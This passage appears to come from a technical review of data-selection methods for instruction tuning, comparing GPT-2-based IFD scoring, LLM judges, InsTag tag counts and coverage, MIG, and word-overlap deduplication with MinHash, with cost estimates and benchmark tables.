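ChatGPT gave each of the 9,229 pairs that Chen and colleagues kept a grade of either 4.5 or 5.0, so a developer who wants only 2,600 of them may have to choose many arbitrarily. The grades were not designed for selecting subsets this small, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they handled ties.

Tied grades can't easily explain the whole result, however. The 15 percent budget is about 7,800 pairs, or 85 percent of those above the original threshold, so if the grades were similar to the original ones, the order of tied pairs could have had little effect on which were selected. Yet GPT-2's lead at this budget was among its largest. The two filters performed equally well at 5 percent, where the coarseness of ChatGPT's grades should have mattered most.

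GPT-4, the judge, might have favoured ChatGPT's selection because both are OpenAI models. But its instructions were to consider the level of detail as well as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. ChatGPT selected pairs for one quality, whereas IFD tends to select stories, essays and lists, which train a model to write long answers. Li and colleagues didn't run the comparison with human judges or on benchmarks with fixed answers, so GPT-4's preference for detailed answers could partly explain the result.

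The ChatGPT comparison also tested only a 2023 judge on one pool of data. A current model would probably make fewer grading errors. In the later T-SHIRT experiments, selecting data by IFD from GPT-2 or by corrected grades from GPT-4o-mini produced models of about equal quality, excluding the school mathematics benchmark. Together, the two comparisons make it plausible that GPT-2 can match a judge on Alpaca-style data, but only the ChatGPT comparison supports the claim that it does better.

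### What the timings measure

The amount of computation alone can't explain the differences in filtering time. The reward model was a version of DeBERTa-v3-large, which has a few hundred million parameters. It should need only a few times as much computation per pass as GPT-2, but it took 175 times as long. LLaMA2-7B has 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but took only 20 times as long. The software and the number of pairs each program processed at once probably explain much of the mismatch. ChatGPT's time depended on how many requests OpenAI's service accepted per minute.

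Diddee and Ippolito (2024) compared the costs in dollars in *Chasing Random*. Grading Alpaca with ChatGPT cost $12.66. Computing IFD with a 7-billion-parameter model took 855 minutes on eight rented GPUs and cost $111.15, about nine times as much. Training on the full pool took 120 minutes and cost $15.60, so on these figures computing IFD cost about seven times as much as the training it was meant to reduce.

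Most of that $111 was due to slow software. By the operation counts below, scoring the pool twice should take less than a quarter of the computation of three training passes, or about 27 minutes on the same machines. IFD's cost in Diddee and Ippolito's test is therefore a poor guide to its cost in a well-written program, though a developer who uses the published code may still have to pay that much.

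### Counting the operations

Counting arithmetic operations avoids these effects of software. A model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because it also requires calculating how each parameter affected the loss, which takes twice as much computation as the first pass. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use these figures in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) counted more exactly for LLaMA2 models and got totals 12 to 20 percent above the six-operation estimate, which makes little difference here.

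Let the scoring model have N_s parameters, the target model N_t, and the pool D tokens. IFD needs two scoring passes. If the developer then trains for three epochs on a share f of the pool, the ratio of the two costs is:

$$\frac{\text{scoring}}{\text{training}}=\frac{2\times 2N_sD}{3\times 6N_t fD}\approx\frac{0.22}{f}\times\frac{N_s}{N_t}$$

With the target model as the scoring model and a budget of 5 percent, the scoring costs 4ND and the training 0.9ND, so the filter costs about 4.4 times as much as the training. For a target model with 7 billion parameters, the ratios are:

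| Scoring model | 5% kept | 10% kept | 15% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| The target model | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The formula slightly overstates the compute IFD needs. The second pass leaves out the request, so if requests make up half of the tokens, the two passes take 3ND instead of 4ND, and the ratio at 5 percent falls from 4.4 to 3.3. IFD also favours long answers, so the top 5 percent of pairs contains more than 5 percent of the tokens and takes more compute to train on.

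Filtering can take more compute than the training that follows and still reduce the total compared with training on the full pool. Training for three epochs on the full pool takes 18ND of compute, while scoring it with the target model and training on 5 percent takes 4.9ND. Training on a random 5 percent takes only 0.9ND, so nearly all the savings from a smaller training set are available without a filter. The filter's extra compute is therefore justified only if the trained model gives better answers.

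Chen and colleagues estimated that selecting data by ChatGPT's grades cut the price of training from $27.31 to $4.78 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from $225.28 to $40.97 for a 13-billion-parameter model. Either saving would cover the $12.66 spent on grading, but training on 9,229 random pairs would have saved about as much without paying for any grades.

A fair test gives the random baseline as much computation as the filter used. The 4.9ND spent on LLaMA2-7B's scores and the training would be enough for three epochs on a random 27 percent of Alpaca. In *Superfiltering*, models trained on random selections approached the full-pool model's score of 1 as the selections grew, so a model trained on 27 percent would probably also score close to 1. The IFD selection scored 1.303. Scoring with the target model therefore seems worth the computation on Alpaca, because spending it on more random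 pairs would bring almost no improvement. Scoring with GPT-2 barely affects the comparison, since it takes no more computation than increasing a random selection from 5 to 5.4 percent of the pool.

Some other measures of difficulty require far more compute. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested one that, like IFD, compares predictions with and without the input, but it requires first fine-tuning two copies of the model on the whole dataset. That is more training than the selection could save, unless many later runs reuse the scores.

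### When a costly filter pays

Yin and Rush studied this trade-off by putting selection and training into one computing budget and asking which combination gave the best model for a particular task. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on subsets of a pool of about 96 million tokens, and tested them on MMLU, BBH and IFEval.

BM25 needed the least compute, almost none. It scores each training example by the words it shares with sample questions from the target task. The method with the next lowest compute used a small embedding model with 220 million parameters. The third used perplexity from a 7-billion-parameter model and needed about a third as much compute as one epoch of training on the full pool. LESS needed the most, nearly twice as much as that epoch. It estimates from the model's gradients how much each example would reduce the loss on the target task.

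With the amount of training data fixed, LESS generally chose the best examples, followed by perplexity. When Yin and Rush included the compute used for selection, BM25 and embeddings were better choices for target models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS were better only when a 7-billion-parameter model chose data for a 70-billion-parameter model, and only with more than 5 percent of the training tokens.

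To find the point where the costly methods start to pay, they fitted a curve to each method's results:

$$P=P_0+(\bar P-P_0)\left(1-e^{-\lambda C/C_{\text{full}}}\right)$$

P₀ is the untuned model's performance and P̄ is the highest performance that training can reach. C is the total computation for selection and training, C_full is the computation needed to train on the full pool, and λ describes how quickly a method turns computation into performance. From the curves for the two smaller models, they estimated that the target model must be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for perplexity-based selection to be worth the computation, and about 10 times as large for gradient-based selection. The results at 70 billion parameters fit this estimate, but they had no model near 35 billion parameters to check the first threshold.

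These ratios favour GPT-2 as a filter for a 7-billion-parameter model. IFD takes two passes and perplexity takes one, so the threshold for IFD might be about 10 for a similar benefit. LLaMA2-7B is 56 times as large as GPT-2, which is well above that threshold, while scoring with the target model itself gives a ratio of 1, which is well below it. The result on Alpaca seems to contradict this because the two experiments differ in what more data can achieve. On Yin and Rush's curve, no method can do better than training on the full pool. In *Superfiltering*, according to GPT-4, training on the 5 percent of Alpaca chosen by IFD produced a better model than training on the full pool, so adding more random data would not have closed the gap.

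Compute-heavy selection is also easier to justify when training runs for more epochs. Yin and Rush trained for only one, and more would make scoring a smaller share of the total compute. Training several models from one pool helps too, because developers can reuse some of the computation. With a 7-billion-parameter model tested on MMLU, LESS matched the best low-compute methods when its compute was divided among 10 tasks and beat them at 20. With a 13-billion-parameter model tested on IFEval, it matched them at two tasks and beat them at five.

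Ivison and colleagues found a selection method that beat random choice by an average of two points while using less total computation, but only when they selected hundreds of thousands to millions of examples. Their method compares each example's representation inside the model with those of examples from the target tasks, so the result doesn't show that IFD would also beat random choice with less computation at that scale.

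### Falling prices

The price of using a language model as a judge has changed more since 2023 than the cost of running GPT-2. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new. After two years, the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year.

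*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. Its index covers posted prices across the market and adjusts them for the models' capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 to 59 percent. Zhu's index better describes the market as a whole, but Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, which is closer to what a developer needs when an older judge was already good enough.

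Diddee and Ippolito's $12.66 for grading Alpaca shows what these rates would mean for a judge of the same quality after two years:

| Assumed fall in price | Grading Alpaca | Grading a million similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.66 | about $243 |
| 40 percent a year | $4.56 | about $88 |
| 4.7-fold a year | $0.57 | about $11 |
| 13-fold a year | $0.07 | about $1.44 |

For a pool the size of Alpaca, all these prices are small enough that the quality of the selection matters more than the cost of the filter. Even for a million pairs, a judge as good as ChatGPT was in 2023 should no longer be expensive. GPT-2 may still be quicker and more convenient. At the speed Li and colleagues reported, it would score a million such pairs in about two and a half hours, and the data never has to leave the developer's computer.

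A developer who wants the best current judge won't see the same savings. The average posted price of the models in Zhu's index rose slightly over the period, because newer and more capable models replaced older ones at similar prices. Some of the newer models also write long chains of reasoning before answering, which adds tokens to every grade. Zhu's data don't establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell, but they cover too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman and Bye's estimate.

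Developers can also run a judge themselves. A 7-billion-parameter judge that reads each pair once and writes only a number needs roughly as much computation as IFD from a model of the same size. The judge has to read a short set of grading instructions with each pair, while IFD needs a second pass. In the DS² experiments, Mistral-7B was about as useful a judge as GPT-4o-mini. IFD from the target model therefore has no clear computational advantage over judging, but IFD from GPT-2 needs far less computation because GPT-2 is so small.

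## Tags for difficulty and diversity

Perplexity and IFD score each pair separately, so a filter based on them can fill a training set with stories and leave out arithmetic. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures based on tags, which are short labels for what a request asks for. It uses the number of tags on a request as a measure of its difficulty, and the range of tags in a chosen set as a measure of the set's diversity.

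### How ChatGPT writes the tags

Lu and colleagues gave ChatGPT one request at a time and asked it to tag the request's main intentions and briefly explain each tag. They didn't supply a fixed list of tags because they thought one couldn't cover everything people ask of a chatbot. For "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy", ChatGPT wrote the tags "food recommendation", "quantity" and "health".

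Across 17 public datasets this produced more than 100,000 different tags, though another passage of the paper puts the number at over 12,000. Many differed only in form, such as "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve". Four cleaning steps reduced them:

| Step | What it does | Tags left |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Drops tags that occur fewer than 20 times | 8,541 |
| Format | Removes capitals and special characters, and reduces words to their stems | 7,157 |
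| Meaning | Merges tags with similar embeddings, such as "information request" and "request for information" | 6,587 |
| Association | Merges tags that almost always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem" | Not given (1,772 merging rules) |

The frequency filter comes first, so it deletes a rare spelling of a tag before the next step can merge it with the common one, and the request loses that tag.

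GPT-4 checked 2,000 tagged requests and found every tag correct on 96.1 percent of them. It also checked whether tags kept the same meaning across requests, and 86.6 percent of 2,000 cases passed. Three people reviewed 40 of the 4,000 cases, and their majority vote found no errors. These checks did not cover missing tags, which would also distort a tag count. Lu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT omits some tags.

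### Tag count, tag coverage and the sampling algorithm

Let T_q be the tags on request q, and T all the tags in the pool. The tag count of a request is the size of T_q. For a chosen set S, Lu and colleagues use the average tag count as complexity and the tag coverage as diversity:

$$\text{average tag count}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q\in S}|T_q| \qquad \text{tag coverage}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{q\in S}T_q\right|}{|T|}$$

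Their sampling algorithm tries to make both high:

1. Sort the pool by tag count, highest first.
2. Start an empty record of tags and go down the list. Take a request if it has at least one tag that is not yet in the record, and add its tags to the record.
3. At the end of the list, empty the record and go through the remaining requests again.
4. Stop as soon as the budget is full.

Suppose that the pool has five requests and the budget is four.

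| Request | Tags | Tag count |
|---|---|---|
| A. Write a Python script that charts sales from a spreadsheet, and explain it to a beginner | Python, data analysis, charts, explanation | 4 |
| B. Write a Python script that charts rainfall from a spreadsheet | Python, data analysis, charts | 3 |
| C. Translate this advertisement into French in under 50 words | translation, advertising, length limit | 3 |
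| D. Suggest a healthy breakfast | food recommendation, health | 2 |
| E. Translate this sentence into French | translation | 1 |

The algorithm takes A, which puts four tags in the record. It skips B, whose three tags are already in the record. C adds three new tags and D adds two, so it takes both. It skips E because C already added "translation". The first pass ends with three requests that cover all nine tags. The second pass starts with an empty record, so B counts as new and fills the budget. The chosen set has an average tag count of 3, compared with 2.6 for the pool, and a coverage of 100 percent.

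With a budget of three, the algorithm would have covered all nine tags, while the three requests with the most tags (A, B and C) cover only seven. But the second pass added B, a near copy of A. The algorithm therefore protects against repetition for only one pass, and a large budget needs many passes.

### The 6,000-example result

Lu and colleagues applied the algorithm to 306,044 examples from four collections. Two came from WizardLM's method of rewriting requests, one from conversations users shared on ShareGPT, and one from UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations. The examples averaged 4.48 tags each, while the 6,000 that the algorithm chose averaged 16.56 and together covered every tag.

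A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on these examples scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, scored 6.39.

The lead is too small to mean much. GPT-4 scored the first model's answers three times and gave 6.49, 6.46 and 6.38, so one of the three scores is below Vicuna's. Vicuna's score came from a public leaderboard. The comparison models' developers trained them separately on other data, so this result can't distinguish the effect of choosing by tags from the effect of a better pool. At most it shows that 6,000 well-chosen examples can produce a competitive score on this test. The model trained on them was weaker in reasoning, where it scored about 5.0 against Vicuna's 5.85.

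### Varying one signal at a time

Two further experiments are more informative because the team trained every model on 6,000 examples from the same pool and included random baselines.

Lu and colleagues built ten sets that each covered all the tags, averaging from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per example. MT-Bench scores rose with the tag count over the whole range, but the trend was unclear between sets with similar counts. All ten sets did better than random choice, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of tag count from that of tag coverage, because the random sets had only about 4.5 tags per example and covered only 71.9 percent of the tags.

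In the second experiment, the team held the average tag count at 5.0 and varied the coverage. Scores rose with coverage overall but levelled off between about 50 and 90 percent. A random set with 71.9 percent coverage did about as well as the set built to cover 70 percent. This suggests that random selection from a large pool already reaches this plateau, and that raising its coverage to 85 percent would help little.

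Tag count can also reflect the length of a conversation, because Lu and colleagues tagged each request separately and then counted the tags of the whole conversation. A long conversation therefore gets many tags even if every request in it is easy. An average of 16.56 tags probably means the chosen set consisted largely of long conversations, which would also have given the model more text to learn from.

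### What tagging costs

A strong model has to write the first tags, so at that stage tagging is no cheaper in kind than judging. Lu and colleagues then used 773,511 tagged examples, less 1,000 held out for testing, to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model as a tagger. Its tags matched ChatGPT's with an F1 score of 31.8 percent when the wording had to be identical, and 73.4 percent when a close meaning was enough. (F1 combines the share of the tagger's tags that are right with the share of ChatGPT's tags that it finds.)

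Developers can now tag a new pool without ChatGPT, but this still takes much more computation than scoring it with GPT-2. The tagger also generates more text than a judge of the same size, because it explains every tag, while the judge can output a single number. But the tagger doesn't have to process the answers, and the same tags can be reused for any number of selections.

### Asking for the difficulty directly

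A developer can ask a model how hard a request is instead of counting its tags. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with requests generated by a language model. An already tuned model is given only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it writes a plausible request and then answers it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct labels each request's difficulty on a five-level scale from "very easy" to "very hard", its quality from "very poor" to "excellent", and its task category. Developers can filter the data by these labels.

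A difficulty label is in effect a grade from a small judge that reads only the request. It rates the request as a whole, while a tag count adds up its parts, so the two can easily disagree. The request for three healthy breakfast foods has three tags, although almost any model can answer it. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" is much harder but might get only two, "mathematics" and "proof". The label should rank these two requests correctly. However, it has only five levels, so a large pool will contain many ties, and it doesn't measure whether a set of hard requests is varied.

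Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, based difficulty on observed failures. They had 18 models answer about 20,000 requests and scored the answers. They subtracted from each score that model's average on requests from the same source, so that a weak model's many failures wouldn't make every request look hard, and averaged the results across the models. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict this difficulty for new requests.

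Even this measure reflects more than difficulty. The team removed requests on which all 18 models scored zero, since these probably contained errors, but that also removed any that were too hard for every model. In some tests, GPT-4o scored lower than small models because it gave correct answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise.

### What tags miss

The tags are based only on the question, so when the same question has a right and a wrong answer, the algorithm takes whichever comes first in the list. This matters less for conversations with strong chatbots than for a pool like Alpaca.

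Coverage also counts a tag that occurs 20 times in the pool as much as one that occurs 20,000 times, so full coverage forces the algorithm to include some very unusual requests. It ignores how similar tags are to each other, too. In an example from Lu and colleagues, "software development" is much closer to "C++ programming" than to "information retrieval". A set that covers the first two tags is less varied than one that covers the first and third, but both have the same coverage.

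### Later comparisons with random choice

In *Diversity as a Reward*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested tag count and tag coverage separately. Their pool held 40,000 examples, drawn equally from four datasets covering common sense, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They chose 8,000 examples with each method and averaged the trained models' scores on seven benchmarks.

| Target model | Random | Highest tag counts | Tag coverage |
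|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.27 | 38.70 | 34.71 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.02 | 52.53 | 52.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.65 | 51.70 | 52.63 |

Selection by tags beat random choice in only one of the six comparisons, and that result depends on one benchmark, HumanEval. Llama solved 24 percent of HumanEval's programming problems after training on random examples, 38 percent after selection by tag count and 10 percent after selection by coverage. Without HumanEval, Llama's average is 39.5 for random choice, 38.8 for tag count and 38.9 for coverage.

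The test was less favorable to tags than Lu and colleagues' experiments in two respects. First, Ling and colleagues didn't merge tags with similar meanings, and when selecting for coverage they kept even tags that occurred only once, so the algorithm collected many accidental labels. Second, most of the requests had few tags. Only 8,211 had more than three, and when selecting by tag count, the team had to fill the remaining places with a random draw from the requests that had exactly four. Tag counts therefore produce ties on a pool of short, single requests, much as a judge's grades do.

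The same experiment gives some evidence that tag count measures more than length. Selecting the longest requests gave averages of 36.64, 51.01 and 52.34, which were worse than those from selecting by tag count for two of the three models.

In *MIG*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the InsTag algorithm on the pool that Lu and colleagues had used and on larger pools. They averaged scores from three conversational tests, graded by an evaluator, and six benchmarks with fixed answers. MIG is their own method, which refines tag coverage.

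| Pool and budget | Target model | Random | InsTag | MIG | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 50,000 of 939,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| | Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 49.9 | 51.7 | – |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, 50,000 of 1 million | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| InsTag's pool, 6,000 of 306,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 |

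InsTag beat random choice in three of the five rows, by about a point each time. The last row nearly repeats the original experiment and helps to explain why Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They tested only on MT-Bench, where the InsTag selection again beat the random one, by 6.56 to 6.34. But on the benchmarks with fixed answers it averaged 46.2, against 49.7 for random choice. It scored 28.7 against 42.7 on HumanEval and 55.1 against 62.3 on MMLU. *MIG* hypothesises that tag counts favour long conversations, which help a model to chat, while examples of mathematics and programming usually consist of a single exchange.

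### Diversity of topics, tags and words

Tags are one of several units for measuring diversity. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared them with tokens and with topics, which they found by clustering whole texts. They measured each kind of diversity in both the requests and the answers. To keep quality even, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron write new answers to all 117,000 requests in their pool. For each measure, they built training sets of equal size, ranging from the least to the most diverse they could make, and used them to train LLaMA-2-7B.

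The table gives the change in score from the least to the most diverse set, according to a straight line fitted through each series. A score of 50 means a tie with a model trained on 10,000 random examples.

| Measure of diversity | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of requests | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of requests | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens of requests | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
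| Topics of answers | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of answers | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens of answers | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Choosing data by request tags worked better than choosing by topic at every set size, which supports Lu and colleagues' decision to break requests into separate intentions. The benefit shrank as the sets grew, perhaps because a large set covers most kinds of request anyway. These gains are measured against deliberately narrow sets, so they overstate what a developer would gain over random choice.

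Variety in the answers' tokens had the largest effect. The measure uses only tokens that occur between 10 and 500 times, which excludes very common and very rare ones. The same kind of variety in the requests lowered the scores, so varied wording evidently differs from varied tasks. Longer answers contain more tokens, which could explain some of the effect, but the relation persisted when the team kept all answers near 500 tokens. Some doubt remains because the evaluator was the model that had written the training answers, and it may have given higher scores to whichever sets best trained models to write in its own style.

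### MIG: giving tags different weights

*MIG* addresses the weaknesses of coverage. In InsTag, a tag is either covered or not. MIG instead gives each tag a running total, to which every chosen example adds in proportion to its quality score. The scores come from models that learned to imitate ChatGPT's ratings. The value of a set S is:

$$E(S)=\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}s_i\,a_{i,t}\Big)^{0.8}$$

Here s_i is the quality score of example i, and a_{i,t} is the share of that score assigned to tag t. The algorithm repeatedly adds the example it estimates will increase E most. The exponent of 0.8 makes each further example on the same tag add less. With quality scores of 1, the first adds 1.00 to the tag's value, the second 0.74 and the eleventh 0.50. A second example on a common subject can therefore still be selected if its quality score is high enough, while InsTag would skip it until the next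 pass.

MIG also counts an example toward related tags. An example tagged "C++" adds something to the total for "software development" if the embeddings of the two tags are similar enough. This sharing accounts for most of MIG's advantage over random choice. On Tulu 3 with Llama, MIG scored 55.3 with sharing and 52.6 without it, while random choice scored 51.8.

The number of tags also mattered. The average score was 54.0 with 839 tags, 55.3 with 4,531 and 53.6 with 6,738. Too few tags can't separate different tasks, and too many include near-duplicates and oddities. The team chose such settings by their results on the same benchmarks, so the lead on a new pool might be smaller, but MIG also beat random choice by 2.0 and 3.9 points on the two other pools. MIG doesn't test tags alone, because its quality scores also reflect a judge's opinion, obtained at lower cost. When the team used tag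 counts as the quality score instead, the results were worse.

### Replacing tags with a few categories

A developer who only wants a balanced set may not need thousands of tags. Mirza and colleagues use seven categories: mathematics, coding, text generation, reasoning, brainstorming, factual questions and extraction from a text. They hand-picked examples of each and used them to train a classifier on top of an embedding model with about 400 million parameters. The classifier agreed with people on 85 percent of MT-Bench's 80 requests, compared with 88 percent for GPT-4o. The labels therefore don't have to come from a strong model, as they did from GPT-4o in TACOS, but they are much less detailed.

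Unlike a list of tags, the categories also let the team check answers in ways that suit the task. For mathematics, a model scores each step of the solution, and the worst step determines the score. For code, a 14-billion-parameter model decides whether the program works and writes an improved version. The program scores higher the less the model changes it. The model's verdicts were right for only 70 percent of 1,000 test programs.

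The method multiplies each example's quality score by its predicted difficulty. It then fills a quota for each category, first with the best example from each of many small clusters and then with the highest-scoring examples that remain.

Mirza and colleagues chose 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and trained five models on them, with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters each. Averaged over the models and 13 benchmarks, their selection did better than choosing at random, picking the longest answers or using the full pool. On MT-Bench it only matched random choice.

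They also built a pool that consisted almost entirely of two of the seven categories. Their method chose 25,000 examples that were balanced across the categories, but a model trained on them was no better than one trained on 25,000 random examples, which kept the imbalance. One possible reason is that a quota for a scarce category leaves few examples to choose from, so the method has to accept weak ones. The team tried only one such pool, but the result is a reason not to pursue balance for its own sake.

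## Word overlap between prompts

Tags can show that two requests are for similar things, but a language model has to label both first. Checking for repetition by word overlap takes less compute. A short program compares the words of two requests and drops one if they share too many.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

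$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

When overlap is measured by single words, "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the war" share five of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.71. "Compose verses on the ocean" shares only "the" with the first prompt, out of ten distinct words, so their overlap is 0.1. A filter that removes prompts with an overlap above 0.7 would discard the war prompt, which is a different task, and keep the ocean prompt, which is the same task in other words.

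Counting single words also ignores their order. One remedy is to count short word sequences, called n-grams or shingles, instead. Another is ROUGE-L, a score devised for comparing summaries. It is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has ℓ words and the texts have m and n words, the score is usually 2ℓ/(m + n).

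| Two requests | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, two-word sequences | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about the sea / Write a poem about the war | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Write a poem about the sea / Compose verses on the ocean | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Translate this French sentence into English / Translate this English sentence into French | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Longer sequences make the measure stricter, because replacing one word changes every sequence that contains it. Suppose a request has 16 different words and a near-copy replaces one in the middle with a new word. With sequences of k words, the overlap is (17 − 2k)/17. That is 0.88 for single words, 0.65 for three-word sequences and 0.41 for five-word sequences, so a threshold that works for one sequence length may be useless for another.

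### Finding similar requests in a large pool

Comparing n requests with one another takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 1.35 billion for Alpaca. At a million comparisons a second, the speed Leskovec (2025) assumes in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, Alpaca would take 23 minutes and a pool of a million requests almost six days.

MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. A hash function gives each word a number that is effectively random but always the same for that word, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each request. Two requests have the same smallest number if the word with the smallest number across both requests appears in both. For the sea and war poems, each of the seven words is equally likely to have the smallest number, and five of them are in both requests, so the chance of a match is 5/7, which is the Jaccard overlap.

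With 100 hash functions, each request gets a signature of 100 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the overlap between the requests. For the two poems, the estimate's standard error is about 0.045.

Comparing all the signatures would still take too long, so the program cuts each one into b bands of r numbers. It compares two requests only if all the numbers match in at least one band. A single band matches with probability s^r, where s is the overlap, so the probability of a comparison is:

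$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

| Overlap s | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |

Leskovec uses 20 bands of five to find overlaps of at least 0.8. These settings also flag 19 percent of pairs with an overlap of only 0.4, but this only adds computing time, because the program can compute the actual overlap before it removes a request. A near-copy that it fails to flag stays in the pool. Ten bands of ten would require far fewer comparisons but miss about a third of pairs with an overlap of 0.8.

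### Overlap filters in use

Developers mostly use overlap to remove near-duplicates. They go through the pool in some order and keep a request only if it differs enough from every request already kept.

*Self-Instruct* (2022) applied this rule while generating data. Its team started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 write new requests, showing it eight existing ones as examples each time. They added a new request only if its ROUGE-L score with every existing one was below 0.7, and ended up with 52,445 requests. Alpaca's developers used a variant of this method, so most of the closest copies had probably been removed before anyone tried to select from the Alpaca dataset.

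A ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7 is stricter than a Jaccard threshold of 0.7. If neither request repeats a word and the shared words come in the same order, ROUGE-L equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard overlap, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.54. MinHash with 20 bands of five would miss about 40 percent of pairs with that overlap, so reproducing the filter with MinHash would require other settings.

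The threshold also affects the cost of generating data. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.7 discards about half of the requests a model writes, which the developer has already paid for. Raising it to 0.85 reduces the loss to roughly 20 percent and would keep the war poem, which scored 0.83.

Word overlap is usually one of several filters. *SeRL* (2025), a method that generates its own problems for reinforcement learning, keeps the overlap threshold of 0.7 and also removes requests that mention pictures or files, and those with fewer than 3 or more than 150 words. To check difficulty, a fourth filter has the model answer each request several times and removes the request if the answers agree too often or too rarely.

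Requests that come with a text are harder to compare. Two different questions about the same long article share nearly all their words if the program includes the article in the comparison. If it leaves the article out, every request to "summarize this article" looks like a copy of the others. Self-Instruct compared only the instructions and allowed several inputs for each instruction.

Embeddings can catch repetition that word overlap misses. Han and Huang use the same rule as an overlap filter but measure similarity by the angle between two requests' embeddings. This should detect that the sea and ocean poems are the same task, but it requires running an embedding model over the pool.

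### Varied wording and the trained model's quality

A more ambitious idea than removing near-copies is that a set with more varied wording will train a better model. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, tested several measures of diversity, including two based on words. They built 53 training sets of 10,000 examples, mostly from WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat, and trained LLaMA-3-8B on each. They correlated each measure with the models' combined results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and did the same for Qwen-2.5-7B with 25 sets.

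| Measure | What it is based on | Correlation, LLaMA | Correlation, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Share of different words within an example | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | The same, adjusted for length | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Embeddings | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Facility location | Embeddings | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Cluster inertia | Embeddings | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| NovelSum | Embeddings | 0.97 | 0.90 |

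The poor results for the two lexical measures are not evidence against an overlap filter, because these measures can't detect repetition between examples. Yang and colleagues computed both within each example and averaged the results. Sets made of one example copied 10,000 times had an average type-token ratio of 0.887, slightly higher than the 0.870 of random selections. Jaccard overlap between the copies would be 1.

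Deliberate repetition also explains some of the embedding measures' success. Nearly half of the LLaMA sets contained copies, from two of each example to 10,000 of a single one. With 100 different examples copied 100 times each, the combined score was −1.35, compared with 1.20 for random selection. An overlap filter would also have caught those copies. Repetition harmed Qwen less. It scored −0.43 with 100 different examples and −0.49 with 10,000 examples from Dolly.

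Yang and colleagues' NovelSum measure adds up each example's distances to all the others, giving the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, the second nearest 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. It also increases distances in crowded regions of the pool, because examples of mathematics or code can have similar embeddings and still teach different things. Without the extra weight for near neighbours, the correlation for LLaMA fell from 0.97 to 0.55. An overlap filter also detects close neighbours, but only by their wording.

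Choosing examples to maximise NovelSum raised LLaMA's MT-Bench score to 6.47, from 6.18 with random choice. A simpler rule, which skips any example whose embedding is too close to one already chosen, has given mixed results. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) reports that it beat both random choice and tag coverage. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it did worse than random choice with LLaMA (a combined score of 1.05 against 1.20) but better with Qwen (1.35 against 0.87).

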